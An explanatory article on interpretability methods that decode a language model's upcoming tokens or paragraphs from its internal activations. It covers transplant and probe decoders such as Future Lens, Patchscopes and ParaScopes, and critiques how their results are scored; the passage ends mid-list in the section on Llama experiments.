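# Decoding a language model's upcoming text from its activations, and how to score the result

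## What activations are and what it means to read future text from them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a large set of numbers, called activations, from the text so far. Since 2023, researchers have built methods, called decoders, that use these activations to predict text the model has not yet written, at first the next few tokens and later whole paragraphs. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers also need a way to score the predictions, because a prediction can resemble the model's later output for reasons that have little to do with the activations.

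The main reason to build such a decoder is to see what a model is about to write before it writes it. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, hope their decoders will lay the groundwork for this kind of monitoring. *Modelling Trajectories of Language Models*, a research agenda from 2023, aimed more broadly to summarise the kinds of longer text a model might produce from a given input, where most methods cover only the next token. Running the model to produce a paragraph takes seconds, so a decoder is worth having only if it takes less compute than sampling many outputs or reveals something the finished text omits, such as what Pochinkov and colleagues call the model's "original intentions".

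### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version replaces each input token with a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes these vectors through 48 layers. Most current chat models use the same general design, the transformer, in different sizes.

In every layer two components act on the vector at each position in the text. The attention module brings in information from other positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms what is already there. Neither component replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. If a_k and m_k stand for what attention and the MLP add in layer k, the vector after layer ℓ is

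h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, derive this formula, leaving out a rescaling step that real models include. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. The stream computes nothing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it.

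After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The stream at each position must therefore end up in a form suited to predicting a single token, and how much it carries about tokens further ahead is an open question. Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect some such information, but not too much. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, the input tokens and output scores mostly use a small fraction of that width, and part of the stream often seems to be reserved for information about tokens other than the present one. But halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one, so a forecast of the coming paragraph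 would have to share limited space with everything else.

An activation is any internal vector the model computes, but in work on future text it usually means the residual stream at one position. Some methods use that stream at a single layer, while others use it at every layer. Pochinkov and colleagues define the input to a decoder as a table with one row per layer. For the largest GPT-2, this table would hold 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 numbers for one token.

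### Attention and re-reading

An MLP works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which read from the current position and all preceding ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025), but never from later ones. A head assigns a weight to each position it can read, combines the vectors there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current vector. An activation therefore contains nothing from the text that follows it, and a decoder that predicts this text correctly must be working from the text so far and what the model has computed from it.

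Because of attention, a model does not need to store all the information about its upcoming text at one position. Suppose a prompt requests a paragraph about soup and then one about bridges. The vectors at the word "bridges" in the prompt remain available to every later token, so attention can retrieve the topic from there when the second paragraph begins. The architecture does not require the vectors of the soup paragraph to hold any information about bridges.

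Training may still favour some preparation, since work done early can save work later. But a decoder that reads one position reads only part of the information available to the model. Pochinkov and colleagues list this among the limitations of their experiments, noting that information about upcoming text may be spread over many tokens.

### Sampling, temperature and the reference text

The logits determine the probabilities, and a random draw then picks the token. The model appends that token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

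A setting named temperature controls how random the draw is. With logits z and temperature T, token i has probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

so that a low temperature favours the token with the highest score. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and that one leads the other by a logit of 1. At T = 1 the model draws the leader 73% of the time, and at T = 0.3 about 97% of the time. Pochinkov and colleagues generated all their text at 0.3, which sounds close to deterministic. Over a paragraph it is less so. In a passage with 100 choices like this one, the model would take the leader every time in only about 3% of cases, and one different word near the start can send the rest of the paragraph somewhere else.

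One internal state is thus compatible with many continuations. The random draws happen after the model has computed the activation, so even a perfect decoder could recover only the distribution of continuations, not which one the draws will produce. Decoders are usually judged against the reference text, the passage that the model actually wrote next, which is one sample from that distribution. A decoded passage may differ from the reference because the decoder is bad, or only because two samples from the same distribution can differ. In the 2025 experiments, the experimenters therefore also had the model write the passage again from its full original context. *ParaScopes: Do Language Models Plan the Upcoming Paragraph?*, a forum account of the experiments, describes these fresh samples as giving "the real distribution" that a decoder should match.

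The choice of test material also depends on the distribution. According to the forum account, the experimenters used text the model had generated because the next paragraph in an existing document might be one the model was unlikely to write, so one could hardly expect to predict it from the model's activations.

### Tools for reading activations and comparing texts

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds a constant. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows only that the information is present in some form, since later layers may never use it, and that low accuracy may mean only that the probe was too simple.

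*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which needs no training. It applies the model's final matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Given the words "model with 175", GPT-2 scores "million" highest in some of the middle layers, though its final prediction is a comma and the real text continues with "billion". The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, which often holds only roughly, and its output is limited to guesses about single tokens. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" to signal that activations hold information the method leaves out.

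One example in the same post appears to show re-reading. The phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice in a short text, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma". At the position just before the second "plasma", the word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the lens finds the word well preserved from layer to layer. nostalgebraist tentatively suggests that early layers keep a rare word at its own position, where later layers can copy it. A decoder applied to the middle layers at the position before the second "plasma" would have missed the word, even though it was the next token.

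Activation transplants, often called "patching", test how a vector affects a model's output. The experimenter runs the model on one text and saves a vector, then runs it on a second text, replaces a vector with the saved one, and observes how the output changes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, saved the update that an MLP in GPT-2 Medium added as the model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they inserted it into runs on a meaningless sequence of words that included "China", "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across the countries they tested, the right capital became the top token 21.3% of the time, and the insertion had no real effect in about 37% of cases. The method extends to upcoming text. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024), Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues moved the activation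 of a paragraph break into another run and found that it carried over much of the following paragraph's context.

A transplant may put the receiving model in a state it never encountered during training, and Barez and colleagues warn that the text it then produces can distort or lose part of what the vector held. Still, a transplant can test whether a model uses the information in its activations, which a probe cannot. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui used probes to read a coming rhyme from the activations of three model families, but patching indicated that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

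The last tool compares one text with another. A text embedding model turns a whole passage into a single vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. (The starting vector of a token inside a language model also goes by the name "embedding", but it is a different thing.) Cosine similarity measures the agreement between two such vectors a and b as

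cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The number is quick to compute and hard to read. It comes with no scale that says how much of the content of a paragraph a similarity of 0.5 represents, and the author of the forum account admits to finding such scores difficult to interpret.

### The decodability hypothesis

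People disagree about whether language models plan partly because they disagree about what "plan" means. Pochinkov and colleagues give a testable definition, under which a model plans at a given scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before it generates that content. They call this the planning decodability hypothesis. For example, if a decoder can recover the subject of the next paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break, the model is planning at the scale of paragraphs. The definition doesn't specify what mechanism put the information there.

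To apply the test, they define a residual stream decoder as any method that reconstructs future content from current activations better than chance. A decoder has three parts: a rule for selecting activations, a mapping from those activations to a prediction, and a measure of how well the prediction matches what the model writes next. Because the measure is part of the definition, the same activations can pass or fail depending on how the text is scored and what baseline counts as chance, so "decodable" is meaningful only when that baseline is stated.

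One of two weaknesses the paper acknowledges is that a sufficiently complex decoder may infer plans that the activations do not contain, because it has learned which things tend to go together. Suppose an activation records only that the current essay is about migraine and is near its end. A decoder that has seen thousands of essays can produce a closing paragraph about managing symptoms, which will score well even though only the topic and the stage of the essay came from the activation. Simple decoders, such as linear maps, reduce this risk but do not remove it.

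Even when the decoder adds little of its own, the information it finds need not be a plan in the ordinary sense. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, point out that the features most useful for the present token may also be the ones that help with later tokens, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports evidence for that explanation in Gemma 2. The forum account makes a related distinction between explicit and implicit steering. In explicit steering, the model represents where the text should end up and would return to that course after a disturbance. A model steering implicitly has likely destinations but only follows learned patterns from one step to the next, so a disturbance may send it elsewhere. Both would pass the decodability test, and the account describes its own results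 as closer to implicit steering.

The second admitted weakness is that a decoder can recover nothing either because the information is absent or because it is present in a form the decoder cannot read. For example, a linear map will miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. Similarly, a decoder that reads only the activations at the paragraph break will miss information held at the prompt's tokens that attention retrieves only later.

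## Reading the next few tokens from one hidden state

The smallest version of the decodability test takes one activation and predicts only the next few tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion parameters and 28 layers. The input was a hidden state, meaning the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at one position after one layer. Training already pushes that state to help predict the next token, so we would expect to find that token there. Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether the state also contains information about later tokens.

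Let x(T) be the last token the model has read, and h(T, ℓ) the hidden state at that position after layer ℓ. Let y(T) be the model's distribution over the next token, x(T+1), so that y(T+1) is its distribution over x(T+2), and so on. The decoder's task is to approximate y(T+N) from h(T, ℓ). N = 0 corresponds to the next token and N = 1 to the token after it. The experiments went up to N = 3.

The paper's main example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". The decoder reads the state at "in", so "New" is the token at N = 0, "York" at N = 1 and "City" at N = 2.

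### Two linear maps and two transplants

The most direct decoder multiplies the state by a learned matrix W and adds a constant b, which gives a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary:

ŷ(T+N) = softmax(W h(T, ℓ) + b)

In the example, a vocabulary map for N = 1 succeeds if it gives "York" the highest score when applied to the state at "in". Each layer and each distance N needs its own map.

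A state map predicts a later hidden state and leaves the conversion into words to GPT-J. It estimates what the residual stream will hold N positions later, after the last layer L, and then applies D, the model's own final step from a state to probabilities:

ĥ(T+N, L) = W′ h(T, ℓ) + b′

ŷ(T+N) = D(ĥ(T+N, L))

Reading the next few tokens from one hidden state extends the logit lens to tokens after the next one. One method maps the hidden state directly to vocabulary scores for a later token. Another maps it to the last-layer state that produces that token, such as the state at "New" from which GPT-J predicts "York". The vocabulary map has about 206 million weights and the state map about 17 million, but the two performed about equally well.

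The fixed-prompt method trains nothing. The experimenter saves h(T, ℓ) from the Madison Square Garden run and starts the model on an unrelated prompt c of M tokens, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". At layer ℓ, the saved state replaces the state at the prompt's last position, and the remaining layers run as usual:

ŷ(M) = G(c; h(M, ℓ) := h(T, ℓ))

Here G is the whole model and := marks the replacement. Nothing in the prompt suggests New York, so if the model now writes "New", the saved state must have contributed to that output. Pal and colleagues tried four such prompts.

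When a transplant fails, the prompt may simply be bad at drawing the information out. The learned-prompt method therefore replaces the words of the prompt with ten trained vectors, which need not correspond to any words. During training, GPT-J's weights stay frozen and only the ten vectors change, so that the distribution after the transplant comes as close as possible to the original one:

c* = the prompt c that minimises KL(ŷ(M+N), y(T+N))

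The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Each layer has its own prompt of only 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 trained numbers, so GPT-J's own weights do nearly all of the decoding. Prompts trained for N = 1 also worked at the other distances, but those trained for other distances did badly at N = 1.

### Samples, measures and results

The text came from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-J. Pal and colleagues used 100,000 token positions to train the linear maps, 10,000 of these to train the prompts, and another 1,000 for testing, with an average of 535 tokens of preceding context. They compared the decoders with GPT-J's greedy continuation, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, which avoids the problem that one state is compatible with many.

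Precision@k is the share of test positions at which the decoder's top guess is among the model's own k most probable tokens. For precision@1, the decoder and the model must have the same top token. Surprisal measures how unlikely the decoder's top guess v is according to the model:

surprisal = −log y(T+N)(v)

A lower surprisal is better. With natural logarithms, a guess that the model gives a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Precision@1 counts every guess other than the model's top token as wrong, while surprisal gives a near miss a better score than a poor guess.

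At N = 1, the learned prompt reached a precision@1 of just over 48%, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline. The bigram model predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from 900,000 documents in the Pile. With 1,000 test positions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap.

The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle of the model, with a peak at layer 14. Accuracy for the ordinary next token was highest at the last layer. The last layers, which prepare the choice of a single token, may discard information about later tokens.

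Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence. At N = 1, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%, 57% when it was between 30% and 60%, 77% when it was between 60% and 90%, and 95% when it was above 90%. This helps anyone monitoring a model judge which predictions to trust. But the confident cases are probably those where the text leaves little choice, such as the rest of a long word or a set phrase. Multi-token names do not explain the result, since accuracy on them was similar or slightly lower, at 44%, 42% and 37% for N = 1, 2 and 3.

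Pal and colleagues write that the learned prompt beat the linear maps after every type of token, but in their figures it scored 23.3% after upper-case tokens with no space before them, against 29.2% for the vocabulary map. Such tokens make up only 2.4% of the test set, or about 24 cases, so this exception may be noise.

### What the decoders were given

Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This favours text that is easy to predict, and a token that follows an easy token is often easy too, so the 48% does not estimate accuracy at an ordinary position. The selection probably helps the bigram model as well, so it affects the gap between the two accuracies less than it affects the 48%.

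A more serious problem concerns the transplants. In the paper's description of the Madison Square Garden example, the model receives the saved state and simply goes on to write "New York City". The formula for the later tokens is different:

ŷ(M+N) = G(c, x(T+1), …, x(T+N); h(M, ℓ) := h(T, ℓ))

The experimenter appends the tokens of the original continuation to the prompt. The model therefore predicts "York" from the saved state and "New", and "City" from the saved state and "New York". The training formula for the learned prompt contains the same tokens, and the accompanying text confirms that the model receives all the correct previous tokens, a practice known as teacher forcing. The linear maps receive only the state.

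The results in the table below reflect this difference. The N = 1 figures are averages of the paper's layer 14 accuracies after short and long tokens, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The N = 3 figures are for each method's best layer.

| Method | Original tokens it receives | Accuracy at N = 1 | Accuracy at N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary map | none | about 25% | about 15% |
| State map | none | about 25% | about 16% |
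| Fixed prompt | N | about 20% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | N | about 49% | 46.9% |

A hidden state should contain less information about tokens further ahead, and the linear maps do become less accurate with distance. The learned prompt's accuracy barely falls, which is what we would expect if each extra step also supplies another correct token.

So the 48% measures how well GPT-J predicts a token from the saved state and the token just before it, not how well one can read two tokens ahead from the state alone. GPT-J could often guess "York" after "New" without a transplanted state. A bigram table gives a rough estimate of how much the preceding token helps, but it is a far weaker predictor than GPT-J. The experiment lacks a control run with the same prompt and intervening tokens but either no saved state or a state from an unrelated text, so nobody can tell how much of the 48% comes from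 the state.

Some of the accuracy probably comes from the hidden state. Accuracy depends strongly on which layer the state comes from, even though the intervening tokens are the same for every layer. That is hard to explain if the state contributes nothing, although each layer also has its own trained prompt, which could account for some of the difference.

The linear maps give cleaner but modest evidence. They beat the bigram model by about five points at N = 1. This lead is slightly more impressive than it looks, because a bigram model ordinarily predicts x(T+2) from x(T+1), a token the maps don't receive. The maps may also miss nonlinear information in the hidden state. On the other hand, GPT-J computed that state from hundreds of tokens of context, while a bigram model uses only one token.

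Besides the intervening tokens, the decoder's own weights can help predict the later text. Pal and colleagues built a visualisation that shows four predicted tokens for every layer and position. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" yield places such as Australia, and layer 25 yields "Back to the Future". The layer 25 state may contain the film's title, or it may contain only the character's name, from which GPT-J, acting as the decoder, can recall the title using its own weights.

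The paper's stated limitations include using only one model, mostly English text and a range of at most four tokens. Researchers have since tested longer ranges on newer models.

### How far ahead the information reaches

Models now often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used the states from such text to predict each of the next eight tokens. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes one state H, adds a learned vector e(δ) for the distance δ, and passes the sum through a small network with a bottleneck of 256 units. The model's own final matrix U then gives the scores:

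P(δ) = softmax(GeLU((H + e(δ)) A) B U)

A and B are learned matrices, and GeLU is a simple nonlinear function. The formula uses no later tokens, so the probe avoids the problem with the transplants.

Xu and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the actual token is among the probe's five best guesses. This is more lenient than precision@1. It also differs from precision@5 in *Future Lens*, where the decoder's single guess is correct if it is among the model's top five tokens.

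Even so, accuracy exceeded 50% for only the next two tokens, and the first of these is the ordinary next token. Xu and colleagues had trained the model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the twelve test tasks to make its reasoning more regular. Longer forecasts worked only on tasks where the reasoning follows a recognisable pattern, such as Parity, in which the model determines whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Accuracy was much lower on all tasks for Qwen3-32B, which had no such training. The two-token result comes from the last layer, however, and in *Future Lens* information about later tokens was easiest to read in the middle layers.

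A separate probe for the final answer gave a similar result on Parity. Its probability for the correct answer stayed near 0.5, which is chance level, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose to 0.97. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" horizon. On easier tasks that depend mostly on knowledge, though, their probe found a rough signal of the answer near the start.

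*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the horizon also depends on the task. It measured the statistical dependence between a model's states before its output begins and its last-layer states later in the output. On text from an artificial grammar, the dependence dropped quickly with distance. On path-finding problems it stayed high, and could peak at a token after the first. A figure such as "two tokens" therefore applies only to a model on the kind of text used to measure it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that these studies don't show how far ahead one can decode events in an open-ended story.

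Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, looked much further ahead, but at numbers only. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses with greedy decoding. Yan and colleagues then predicted a later number from an earlier state φ(t) with a linear regression:

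y(t+Δ) = φ(t) · w + b

The offset Δ ran from 0 to 172 tokens, or up to 58 numbers ahead. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of the weights in w to zero. They reported R², the share of the variation in the later numbers that the regression accounts for.

R² dropped sharply as the offset grew, in line with the short horizons found elsewhere. Yan and colleagues then fixed the offset at eight tokens and measured R² at successive positions in the sequence. As the models wrote more, R² rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1.0 for Qwen. Their explanation is that a human-written prompt leaves a model uncertain about what should follow, so its early plan shifts, and that the plan settles as the model writes more of its own text, which is more familiar to it.

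Overfitting or repetitive text could also explain the rise. Each regression at a fixed position had 69 examples and several thousand inputs, and the paper describes no test on held-out sequences. LASSO limits overfitting but does not rule it out. Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself, and if the numbers fall into a pattern, the preceding text is enough to predict the next ones. A regression on the earlier numbers alone would have shown whether the hidden states improve the prediction.

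### Drafting tokens and counting how many the model accepts

Predicting several tokens at once can speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a faster predictor drafts the next few tokens and the full model checks them. The check is fast because a transformer can process the whole draft in parallel, whereas it must generate its own tokens one by one.

The version in *SEED* (2026) shows how the scoring works. The model computes its own top token at every position of the draft and compares the two from left to right. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, discards the rest, and puts its own token where the mismatch occurred. If d(i) is the drafted token at position i and g(i) the model's greedy choice, the number of accepted tokens is

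a = the largest j for which d(i) = g(i) at every i from 1 to j

The output is the same text the model would have written alone, so a bad draft only slows generation. The accepted length is the average of *a* over many drafts. Systems differ in whether they also count a token from the full model.

Chintha, Biringa and colleagues (2026), in *Next Token or Vector?*, built a drafting system named CADENCE around Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights they left unchanged. It is close to a decoder of upcoming text because everything it drafts comes from the states at one position. The system works in these steps:

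1. It joins the states from the last three layers at the current position and projects them to a single vector.
2. From that vector, five small networks predict a span of one to five tokens, one network for each length. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution over vectors of 512 numbers, with a mean and a spread.
3. A further network, the router, looks at the context vector and all five predictions and chooses a length k, or chooses not to draft.
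4. A shared decoder turns the mean for length k into k tokens at once.
5. Llama's own next token goes in front of these k tokens, and Llama checks the resulting draft.

The decoder drafts a span starting at the token after next (N = 1 in the notation of *Future Lens*) and does not receive the next token. Llama supplies the first token, so the accepted length is always at least one.

On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, Llama accepted the complete draft 74.3% of the time when the router chose k = 1, and 30.7% when it chose k = 5. The average accepted length at k = 5 was 3.57 out of a possible six. The average over all steps, including those without a draft, was 1.56. Text generation was about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

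The 30.7% applies only to the few positions where the router predicted that a long draft would succeed. An appendix gives results for every position in 80 answers. At 43% of the positions, no draft matched Llama's continuation in full. The longest matching draft had one token at 31% of positions, two at 16%, three at 6%, four at 2% and five at 1%, according to sums of the appendix's figures. These figures avoid the selection in *Future Lens* and come from a trained nonlinear decoder, but they still show information fading within a few tokens.

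The longer successes are mostly formulaic. In the examples that Chintha and colleagues print, Llama accepts several tokens at once in "it's essential to", "Step 2:" and "for i in range", but fewer at the start of sentences, at words such as "gentle" and at numerical answers. A high accepted length shows that the text was predictable from the states, but much of it may be predictable from the preceding words alone. *SEED* warns that when models were forced to keep writing after the end of an answer, their output became repetitive and the drafts looked more accurate than they were in normal use.

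### Why exact match fails for paragraphs

Accepted length is an exact-match score, which is right for speculative decoding because the aim is to reproduce the model's text exactly. It has no adjustable scale and needs no judge, but it gives no credit for anything after the first difference. If the model writes "The bridge opened in 1937" and the decoder produces "In 1937 the bridge opened", the accepted length is zero. A draft that begins "The bridge" and then describes a card game scores higher, at two, even though its meaning is different.

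Longer drafts are less likely to match in full. If each token has a 90% chance of matching, a five-token draft matches in full 59% of the time, and a 100-token draft about 0.003% of the time. *SEED* reports the same tendency for short drafts on mathematics problems, with one candidate token at each step. When the draft grew from four tokens to eight, the average number accepted rose only from 2.67 to 3.67, and the share of drafted tokens accepted fell from 69% to 47%.

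With random sampling, even a second sample from the same model would usually fail an exact-match test. In the earlier example of 100 two-way choices at a temperature of 0.3, two fresh samples would agree on every choice only about once in 1,000 attempts. A perfect decoder could do little better, so its exact-match score would be almost the same as that of a decoder that read nothing from the activations.

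We can realistically hope that a decoder will recover an upcoming paragraph's subject, some of its details and perhaps their order. Scoring this requires a measure of similarity in meaning, such as the cosine similarity of text embeddings. Transplanting activations can produce entire paragraphs when the model continues writing without the original tokens. Using such a measure, Pochinkov and colleagues found that the information in their activations was comparable to a lookahead of five to ten tokens.

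## Continuing from a transplanted activation in an empty prompt

*Future Lens* fed the original tokens back to the model after each transplant. A continuation decoder instead puts the saved activation into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the same model write a whole paragraph, so each new token depends only on the activation and the words the model has already written.

### Patchscopes, the general recipe

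Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed a general scheme of this kind, in which a language model puts hidden states into words. The state comes from a model M reading a text S, at position i and layer ℓ. To decode it, the experimenter chooses a second prompt T, a position i* in that prompt, a model M* to run on it, a layer ℓ*, and a function f that may transform the vector on the way. M* processes T as usual up to layer ℓ*, where the experimenter makes the replacement

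h*(i*, ℓ*) := f(h(i, ℓ))

and the remaining layers run from there. Several older methods fit this scheme. The logit lens moves a vector straight to the last layer without changing it, and the transplants in *Future Lens* keep the model and the layer but change the prompt. M* can also be a larger model than M, if it is better at describing what the vector contains.

The second prompt determines what kind of information the output contains. In one experiment, this prompt listed a few names with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder, "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the state at "x" with the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. With the state from either of the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only Wales. With the state from layer 5, it described the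 title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with the state from layer 6, it named Diana.

Once a vector is moved to a new prompt, nothing more from the original text can reach the output. But the layers that run after the replacement can add information that the vector didn't contain, as with the film title in *Future Lens*. If the prompt is "The largest city in x" and the model answers "New York City", the vector may have held only the country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that such information can be decoded with the help of the later computation.

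Their scoring was also generous. In tests of this kind on GPT-J, they counted an answer as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for at least one target layer. This allowed 28 attempts per state, compared with one for the linear probe. The transplants beat the probe on six of twelve tasks.

Longer outputs have a further problem, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. If the experimenter replaces the vector at "x" only at layer 10, the vectors from the first nine layers at that position still represent "x" and can affect later tokens through attention. A one-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because no later token is involved. In the experiment with names, the descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that contamination caused the decline, and suggest replacing the vectors at several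 layers at once as a possible solution.

### From a paragraph break to a paragraph

The workshop paper that Pochinkov and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, replaces the vectors at every layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model for two paragraphs on different topics, and let it write both.
2. Save the activations at the double newline between the paragraphs, from every layer.
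3. Start a new run on a prompt that contains only the marker for the start of a text and a double newline.
4. At every layer, replace the activations at this double newline with the saved ones.
5. Let the model write on, and compare the result with the original second paragraph.

Let i be the position of the original paragraph break. In the new run the start marker is at position 0 and the double newline at position 1, so the replacement is

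h*(1, ℓ) := h(i, ℓ) for every layer ℓ

The model draws its first new token from the saved last-layer vector, with exactly the probabilities it had at that point in the original run. After that, the altered position can influence the text only through attention. When the model processes the first new token, each attention head can read the start marker, the altered break and the new token itself. At the break, the head finds the same vectors as in the original run. (Gemma and Llama, the models in these experiments, encode position through the distance between tokens, so it makes no difference to the tokens just after the break whether it was the 2nd or the 150th token.)

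The start marker has nothing before it, so its vectors contain nothing about the original text. Any information from the original context in the new paragraph must therefore come through the one altered position. In the original run, the model could also attend to the request and the first paragraph.

This can distort the output even if the break contains the right information. An attention head's weights add up to one, so a head that would have attended to the request spreads its weight over the few positions that remain. The altered break also competes with more positions for attention as the text grows. After 50 new tokens, it is one of 52 positions, and 50 of those hold the model's own writing, so a wrong guess in the first sentence becomes context for the second.

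Pochinkov and colleagues had some evidence that the break was a good place to look. Around the change of topic, the model attended almost exclusively to tokens in the same paragraph, which suggests that the second paragraph takes little from the first. But these measurements cover the area around the break, so they don't show how much the model attends to the request, which names the second topic.

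### The Gemma experiment

The 2024 experiment used Gemma 2 9B, an open 42-layer model from Google, at a temperature of 0.3. Each prompt asked the model to write about one topic and then another in a given number of words, without headings or comments. The model wrote 50 original texts for each of 20 topic pairs, 1,000 in total.

To score the decoded paragraphs, Pochinkov and colleagues computed a text embedding of each one and measured its cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from the embedding of the original paragraph. For comparison, they had the model generate text from the empty prompt alone, and from the empty prompt followed by the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph.

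| Added to the empty prompt | Mean cosine distance to the original | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| First token of the original | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| First two tokens of the original | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Saved activations | 0.214 | 0.210 |

Text from the blank prompt was almost unrelated to the original, while text from the transplant was fairly close to it. The standard deviation of the transplant's cosine distances is almost as large as their mean, and cosine distance cannot be negative, so many of the decoded paragraphs must have been very close to the original and a minority far from it.

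Pochinkov and colleagues point out that the transplant has an unfair advantage, because the saved last layer fixes the probabilities of the first token and so practically determines how the model begins. Their runs with revealed tokens address this objection, and the one-token run does so well. That run gives the model the actual first token, and so at least as much information about that token as the saved vector does, yet its texts are almost three times as far from the original as the transplant's.

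Revealing two tokens closes 88% of the gap between the blank prompt and the transplant. This is probably because a paragraph about a requested topic often begins by naming it, and the model can then write the rest from general knowledge. Pochinkov later said the prompts told the model not to name its topics, which would weaken this explanation, but no such instruction appears in the 2024 paper.

The evidence that the transplant beats two tokens is also weaker than it looks. The paper gives a t-value of −8.79 and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The table's means and standard deviations give nearly the same t-value if all 1,000 texts count as independent. But 50 texts share each prompt, and at a low temperature they probably resemble each other. If all 50 behaved identically, there would be only 20 cases, and the same calculation would give a t-value of about −1.3, a difference that chance could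 easily produce. The true t-value lies between these two. Averaging the difference within each topic pair and testing the 20 averages would avoid this problem. The transplant's lead over the blank prompt and over one token is large enough to be statistically significant even with 20 cases.

The experiment also lacks a ceiling, which would be the distance between two ordinary samples from the same prompt. Without it, we can't tell how good a distance of 0.214 is. It could have been computed from the 50 originals for each topic pair.

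### Harder topics

Pochinkov and colleagues tried dozens of more complex topics to find out whether the break contains more than the next word or two. They did not score the results, but they print informative examples.

One original began "Alternative energy storage is now a crucial topic". All three transplants produced paragraphs about alternative energy sources such as solar and wind power, but not storage. The word "Alternative" and some general knowledge would be enough to produce this.

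For the topic "Astrophysics recent findings", the texts generated from all three transplants began with "Recent" and went on to discuss artificial intelligence, one of them its use in healthcare. The transplanted activations seem to have conveyed the first word of the text but not its topic.

A third topic, renewable energy sources, gives better evidence for the method. All three transplants happened to open with a disclaimer beginning "It is important to note that". In two of them, the model completed a sentence about general knowledge and professional advice, then wrote "Renewable energy sources are becoming increasingly popular". Nothing in the disclaimer pointed to energy, so the model must have picked up the topic by attending to the altered break, more than a dozen tokens earlier. The third transplant turned to AI in healthcare again, which may be Gemma's default subject when it has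 little information.

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude from these trials that the break holds enough information for only part of the topic.

### The Llama version and its data

In 2025, Pochinkov and colleagues applied the same procedure to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 28 layers. They kept the temperature of 0.3 and let the model write up to 128 tokens after each transplant. The method still required no training. The setup differed slightly because Llama's vocabulary combines a full stop and the double newline after it into a single token, so the saved activations often came from a token that also ends a sentence.

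The larger change was in the texts. Twenty topic pairs are a narrow basis for a general claim, so they built a much more varied data set:

1. They took a million passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
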